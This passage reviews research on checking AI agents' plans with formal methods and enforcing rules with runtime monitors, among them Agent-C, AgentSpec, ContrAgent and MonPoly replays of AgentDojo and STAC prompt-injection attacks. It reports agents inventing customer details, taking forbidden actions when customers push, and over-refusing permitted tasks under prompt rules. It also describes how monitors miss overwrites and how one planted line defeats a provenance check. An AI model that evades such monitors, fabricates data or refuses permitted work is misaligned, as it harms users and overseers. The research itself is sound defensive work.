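One way to check planning files is to run the plans they produce. *PDDLCoder* (2026) introduces a benchmark with 23 domains in which a model writes both the domain file and the problem file, and a simulator executes the resulting plans. Many different files can correctly describe the same task, so the benchmark does not test whether the files are equivalent to a reference. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a planner to check whether generated specifications are executable. But one successful plan exercises only part of a specification. If a domain file wrongly lets the agent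 delete without copying first, a plan that happens to copy first will not reveal the error.

Researchers can also check a translation against safety rules that experts wrote beforehand. In *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model*, Li, Tian and Zhong (2025) have a language model translate a driving task into a formula, and then check that every run the formula allows obeys those rules. If a run breaks a rule, the model receives that run as a counterexample and tries again. The finished formulas never violated the rules.

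This is the right direction of implication for safety, but it does not show that a formula captures the task. A self-contradictory formula, for example, passes the check because it allows no runs. The method also assumes that the preset rules are correct. In the paper's worked example, a car is overtaking in the right lane, but the preset "safety" rule refers only to turns, distances and arrival at the destination. A formula can comply with that rule without requiring the driver to avoid the other car.

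### Checking a plan before the agent acts

If an agent writes out its whole plan, a checker can examine it before the agent does anything irreversible. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to translate a planning problem and a proposed plan from English into a model for the model checker NuSMV. Each fact became a true-or-false variable, and each action became a change to those variables, allowed only when the action's preconditions held. An extra variable kept the actions in order. The language model also wrote the goal as the formula ◇goal, meaning that the goal is eventually reached, and NuSMV checked whether the plan satisfied it.

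They compared this method with simply asking the language model whether the plan was valid. The F1 score combines precision, the share of accepted plans that really are valid, with recall, the share of valid plans that the method accepts:

| Model | Method | No verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | formal check | 34.61% | 59.19% | 45.54% | 51.48% |
| GPT-5 | formal check | 6.87% | 99.44% | 93.34% | 96.30% |
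| GPT-4o | direct judgement | 0% | 97.00% | 67.99% | 79.95% |
| GPT-5 | direct judgement | 0% | 99.65% | 99.65% | 99.65% |

GPT-5 is far better than GPT-4o at writing formal models, and nearly all of its files had correct syntax. The accuracy scores exclude cases in which NuSMV could not read the file. Counting those cases as wrong lowers GPT-5's accuracy with the formal check from 95.89% to about 89%. GPT-5 was more accurate when it judged directly, without the formal check, and took about a third of the time.

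Ramani and colleagues nevertheless favour the formal check because direct judgement offers no guarantee. The formal check's guarantee covers only the last step, from the NuSMV file to the verdict. A language model still writes the file, and some of GPT-5's files passed verification without fully reflecting the original plan. The F1 score does not measure this problem, since an inaccurate file can still produce the right verdict. The formal check's practical advantage is that it leaves a file a person can inspect and correct.

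Starting from the formal model avoids this uncertainty. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026) began with PDDL files for 50 tasks, had GPT-5 describe them in English, and checked the descriptions by hand. The agents saw only the English, while the hidden PDDL files determined whether each action was possible and whether the goal had been reached. An error in the English could therefore make a task unfair, but could not make an invalid plan count as valid.

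The experiment comprised 1,800 trials with four models, six ways of prompting and three agent designs. The best combination solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to write a complete plan first, but no agent solved more than 40% when acting step by step. Most failures occurred because the agent attempted an impossible action, which ended the trial.

Acting step by step was not inherently harder, because an agent had enough steps to read the full description, work out a complete plan and then carry it out. The agents instead changed the world far more often than they checked its state. Under the evidence rule, they often acted on facts that nothing in their trace supported.

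Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the agents recognised this in fewer than 10% of attempts. On Bratman's account of intention, believing that a goal is impossible gives an agent a reason to abandon it, but these agents rarely formed that belief. The four models tested included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which was small and already old, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

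Developers can also check an agent's workflow before the agent produces a plan. For the refund agent, Barke and Murali propose three checks. A refund must be positive and no larger than the order total. Every order number must come from the user or an earlier tool result, which would catch invented ones. No path through the workflow may reach the refund before the agent has established that the item was returned. To check the paths, an analyser can use a model that allows more behaviour than the real agent has, though this produces some false alarms.

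The AgentProof tool does something similar for workflows built with four common frameworks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports that AgentProof found structural defects in 27% of 18 workflows and that 55% violated a policy on human approval. The tool can check a graph with up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second.

AgentProof can be this fast because it checks a finite graph that is fixed in advance. Most deployed agents choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete graph to check. Exhaustive checking is also still limited to short plans. The verified systems in the review handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a software-engineering task may need hundreds.

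## Enforcing rules while an agent runs (2000 to 2026)

A runtime monitor can enforce rules even on an agent without a complete plan. It checks each action just before the agent carries it out and blocks any that would break a rule. The check doesn't depend on how the agent chose the action, so it works for a language model as well as for a hand-written program.

### Rules a monitor can enforce

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if all it can do is watch a program's steps and stop the program. Such a monitor has three limitations:

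- It sees only one run, so it cannot enforce a rule that compares several runs, such as a ban on leaking a secret.
- It cannot see the future. If a run is unacceptable now but a later step would make it acceptable, the monitor has to stop it anyway, because the program might halt before taking that step.
- It must reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

These limitations mean that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties. For the file-deletion agent, it can enforce "no deletion before a successful copy" but not "eventually done", because stopping the agent cannot make it finish the job.

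A monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties. Schneider's example is a limit on how many seconds a user may have to wait for a resource. The monitor cannot stop time from passing, and halting the program doesn't shorten the wait. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it, because a halted program takes no steps.

A monitor that can also insert or suppress actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, if every deletion must eventually be logged, the monitor can write the log entry itself.

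### Verdicts on an unfinished run

Temporal formulas describe complete runs, but a monitor has to evaluate an unfinished one. If it treated the run so far as complete, "eventually done" would be false at the first step, though the agent may still finish. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, therefore uses three verdicts. A formula is *true* if every possible continuation of the run satisfies it, *false* if every continuation violates it, and *inconclusive* otherwise.

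The monitor for "no deletion before a successful copy" needs three states. It starts in *no copy yet* and reads three kinds of event:

| State | Success report | Failure report | Delete | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no copy yet | go to *copy exists* | stay | go to *violated* | inconclusive |
| copy exists | stay | stay | stay | true |
| violated | stay | stay | stay | false |

Here it is on a trace from the careful agent and a trace from the hasty one, when the first attempt to copy fails:

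| Event | Careful agent | Verdict | Hasty agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | failure report | inconclusive | failure report | inconclusive |
| 2 | success report | true | delete | false |
| 3 | delete | true | | |

To enforce the rule, the monitor checks each action before it happens and blocks it if it would make the verdict *false*. It therefore stops the hasty agent from deleting the original. It must allow actions that leave the verdict inconclusive, or the agent could never make a copy.

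A monitor can never give a definite verdict on some rules, such as "whenever the agent deletes a file, it eventually logs the deletion". After any finite trace, the agent might still log every deletion, or it might delete another file and never log it. A monitor can check such a rule only if someone adds a deadline or the session ends.

Unlike a shield, this monitor has no model of the disk, so it cannot predict that an action will put the file at risk. It also depends entirely on the events it receives, so an incorrect report of success still leads to a lost file. Schneider points out that a rule about sending messages works only if the designer has identified every way to send one, including obscure ones. Likewise, this monitor checks only for deletions, so it misses an agent destroying a file by overwriting it. The designer must also prevent the agent from altering the monitor, which needs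 particular care if the agent can write and run code.

### Rules on individual tool calls

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, apply this idea to language-model agents. An AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers it, conditions to check, and a response. For the file agent, a rule might be:

```
rule @copy_first
trigger delete
check !has_good_copy
enforce stop
end
```

The response can be to end the run, ask the user, carry out a preset action, or have the language model reconsider. The rule language has no temporal operators, so any reasoning about earlier events has to be in the code for a condition. A condition such as `has_good_copy` is an ordinary program that receives the user's request and the trace.

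Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three domains. On 750 risky programming requests, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Wang and colleagues report stopping over 90% of unsafe executions, which fits these counts if two categories are excluded because the agent's code did not contain the requested bug. Acting as the user, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. The rules cut a household robot's completion rate for hazardous tasks to zero in all ten categories, from as high as 78.57%. Its completion rate for safe tasks fell only from 58.62% to 54.26%. In eight driving scenarios, a self-driving system using the rules obeyed the law every time.

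These figures show that the language can express the rules and that enforcing them adds little overhead. They are weaker evidence about unforeseen hazards, because Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a tenth of the examples caught 87.26% of the remaining risky code and 70.96% of the robot's hazards. The driving rules it wrote without examples prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios.

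### Checking a call as the model writes it

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, adds explicit rules about order. Its language has five main predicates: *Before*, *After*, *Seq*, *Forall* and *Exists*. The file agent's rule becomes:

```
Before(delete(file=f1), True,
       r:copy(file=f2), f1 == f2 && output(r) == "success")
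```

Before the agent deletes a file, it must have called the copy tool on *the same file* and received a success report. The simple automaton above would need a separate instance for each file. Otherwise, a successful copy of one file would allow the agent to delete another. Rules can also query the tools' data, for example to check that an order belongs to the logged-in customer.

When the model writes a tool call, Agent-C adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into first-order logic. The solver Z3 then looks for a continuation that satisfies the rules. If there is none, the verdict is *false* and Agent-C discards the call. With an open-weight model, it backtracks to the start of the call and has the model generate another. Commercial providers don't expose all the probabilities this requires, so for their models Agent-C sends the whole prompt again. If the model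 keeps failing, Agent-C records an error message in place of a call.

Kamath and colleagues prove that, for every model, if the trace complies with the rules before a call, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. The guarantee is weaker for rules that require a later action, as Schneider's result would suggest. If the agent tries to finish before taking a required action, Agent-C can only end the run in an error state.

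They tested five models on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customers of a shop or an airline under a written policy. *Conformance* is the share of runs that broke no rule, and *utility* the share in which the agent also completed the task. These are some of the results for the 115 shop tasks:

| Model | Conformance alone | With Agent-C | Utility alone | With Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
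| Qwen3-8B | 23.48% | 100% | 11.30% | 42.11% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.69% | 100% | 25.52% | 53.31% |
| GPT-5 | 91.88% | 100% | 71.01% | 73.62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.04% | 100% | 76.52% | 80.46% |

Conformance was also 100% on the 50 airline tasks, but utility was only 35% to 44%. In another 17 shop tasks, the customer tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the forbidden action in 29% of these tasks on its own and in none with Agent-C. With the same policies written in its own language, AgentSpec gave Qwen3-32B 84.06% conformance and 37.39% utility on the ordinary shop tasks. On the airline tasks, however, its utility was slightly higher than Agent-C's. Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds per task with Agent-C and 333 when unrestricted.

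The theorem implies 100% conformance, so the measurement mainly shows that the software works. Utility is the more informative result because the theorem does not guarantee that the agent will complete any tasks.

The theorem also depends on what the trace records. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before some actions, so Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool to record it. As they describe it, the tool only adds an entry to the trace, so an agent that called it without asking the customer would apparently still conform.

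### Blocking, warning and stopping

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) measured how a monitor's response after blocking an agent's action affects the result. Their rules are formulas of first-order temporal logic, which can refer to particular files, records or arguments in the trace. For example, the rule □(search → ◇cite) requires a citation after every search. Before each tool call, the monitor checks the trace with the proposed call added. It checks rules like this one only when the run ends, because no unfinished trace can violate them.

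They compared three settings. In the baseline, the agent runs freely. Under *block-and-warn*, the monitor blocks a violating call and explains why, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it. Under *soft-block*, the monitor ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The score is the weighted share of rules that the finished trace satisfies, averaged over 360 runs:

| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
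|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Warnings helped five of the seven models, even though the agents could ignore them, and the agents rarely repeated a blocked call. Stopping the run gave the worst score for three models in the table, though Elkoussy and Perez count four. They say stopping does harm because a stopped agent cannot recover from its mistakes. Part of the harm probably comes from rules that require certain calls, since a stopped agent never makes the required calls that remain.

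The tests used artificial tools that do arithmetic, so a blocked call did no damage. Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a real transaction halfway can cause harm. For example, if a file agent moves a database in two steps, a monitor that allows the first and blocks the second may leave the database unusable.

They also used the score as a training reward. A small model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 0.562 to 0.775 on the full benchmark, and its share of correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%. This training makes violations less frequent but doesn't guarantee that the model obeys any rule.

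### Contracts between an agent and its environment

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) splits each requirement into an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, a shop might assume that its policy service supplies valid authorisation, and require the agent to get approval before any refund and to pay back no more than $42. The paper's system, ContrAgent, translates both parts into automata over tool calls. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, the call violates the guarantee and ContrAgent blocks it.

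A contract's status is *idle* once its assumption has permanently failed, *fail* if its guarantee has permanently failed while the assumption has not, and *active* otherwise. An operator can therefore see whether to investigate the agent or its environment. ContrAgent also tracks duties the agent has not yet carried out, reminds the agent of them at the end of the session, and then counts any that remain as failures. It can also detect conflicting contracts before the agent starts.

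One test used SOPBench, which covers seven kinds of customer service. In some tasks the operating procedure permits what the customer wants, and in others it forbids it. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, the average results were:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
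| second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompt and the second model made the agent refuse many permitted tasks, and with the prompt these refusals became more frequent as the number of rules grew. With a weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of the forbidden tasks, while the contracts still blocked 98%.

This benchmark suits a monitor well because when the procedure forbids a task, blocking it is the correct outcome, and the agent doesn't have to find another way to finish.

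### Replaying recorded attacks

A monitor can also check recorded traces, so it can be compared with others on benchmarks that other researchers use. AgentDojo hides an attacker's instructions in emails, web pages and other data that an agent reads. STAC contains 483 attacks made up of tool calls that mostly look harmless individually. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed runs from both benchmarks through MonPoly, an existing monitor for first-order temporal logic with time limits.

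They wrote five general rules. Each requires an earlier approval before one type of risky action, such as deleting something, paying someone or sending data out. The results were:

| Recorded runs | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| STAC attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| AgentDojo runs without an attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |

Two other monitors flagged the same STAC attacks. The advantage of temporal logic could not appear on AgentDojo because the benchmark's traces never record approvals. The rule "no deletion without an earlier approval" therefore flags every deletion, as a list of forbidden verbs would. In the banking tasks, the rules caught 97.4% of successful attacks but also flagged 79.2% of legitimate runs, because most banking involves moving money.

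Recording an approval isn't enough if the approval isn't tied to a particular object. In one STAC attack, the agent searches a database, reads from it, calls a confirmation tool and then deletes something. The general rule only requires an approval before the deletion, so it accepts this trace regardless of what was approved.

More specific rules can check where a value came from, for example whether a payee appeared in a trusted record. But an attacker can write into the data the agent reads, and one line planted there defeated a simple version of this check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the lookup that produced it stopped this attack without adding false alarms.

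Xiao and colleagues also replayed AgentDojo runs. For GPT-4o under the benchmark's main attack, their contracts cut the attackers' success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%, with one fewer legitimate task completed. The contracts used more information, because the list of legitimate targets for each task came from the benchmark's own solutions and starting data. A deployed monitor would need another source for that list. Across all 22 models tested, most of the attacks that the contracts missed involved no malicious tool call. Some, for example, only changed the agent's written answer.

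Neither replay shows what an agent would have done after being blocked. It might have finished the task properly, given up, or tried another forbidden action.

### Blocked actions and completed tasks

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied live agents on the same 165 τ-bench tasks that Kamath and colleagues used. A verifier examined each proposed action and could reject it up to three times in a turn. With one model, it intercepted 94.1% of forbidden proposals on the shop tasks. Yet in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. These are the results without a verifier and with one that had the policy in its prompt:

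| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, verifier | Completed safely, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The rate of safe completion was already between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier, so blocking did not cause the low rate. Adding the verifier did little to raise that rate, and the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

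Sah and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to agents being unable to find a permitted alternative after a rejection. Their figures only partly support this, because agents rarely succeeded with or without a rejection. They completed 21.3% of tasks when nothing went wrong and 18.7% when the verifier rejected something but no tool returned an error.

The verifier also missed violations. After three rejections in one turn, the agent's last proposal went ahead anyway, but this happened in only 28 runs, one of which completed its task, so almost every unsafe completion must have used actions that the verifier had approved. Invented customer details were by far the most common violation in the shop tasks. The verifier was the same small language model as the agent, working from text, and could not reliably detect them. A separate audit program checked for them afterwards. In one shop run without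 a verifier, the customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted it.

This result is compatible with Agent-C's 100%, because that figure measures only conformance. An agent that refuses every request has 100% conformance but completes no tasks. The Agent-C figure to compare with "under 5%" is its utility, which ranged from 35% to 80%.

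That is still a large difference, and model size doesn't explain it. Qwen3-8B with Agent-C completed 42% of the shop tasks within the rules, while the similar-sized GLM-4-9B with a verifier completed 3%. One likely reason is that a solver with access to the shop's data is a better checker than a small language model. The studies also count violations differently. The login rule that Kamath and colleagues print requires the agent to have looked up an email address belonging to the order's owner, but doesn't restrict where the agent got the address. An agent that guessed the right address would satisfy this rule but fail the audit by Sah and colleagues.

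A single strict rule can bring the rate of safe completion close to zero. Xiao and colleagues checked recorded runs on a newer version of τ-bench and found that 97% to 99% of Claude 3.7's successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. This violates the policy, but it is much less serious than giving a stranger access to an account.

The two headline results differ in certainty. Agent-C's conformance rests on a proof, so it is as reliable as the rules, the recorded events and the software. Its utility figures come from one team and three trials per setting. The "under 5%" figure comes from one study of two small models, and Sah and colleagues describe the 94% in one place as a share of actions and in another as a share of runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* gives the finding its lowest certainty rating and notes that nobody has replicated it independently.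 The finding is good evidence that blocking actions does not by itself produce safe completions, but a poor basis for predicting how often a stronger agent would complete a task safely.
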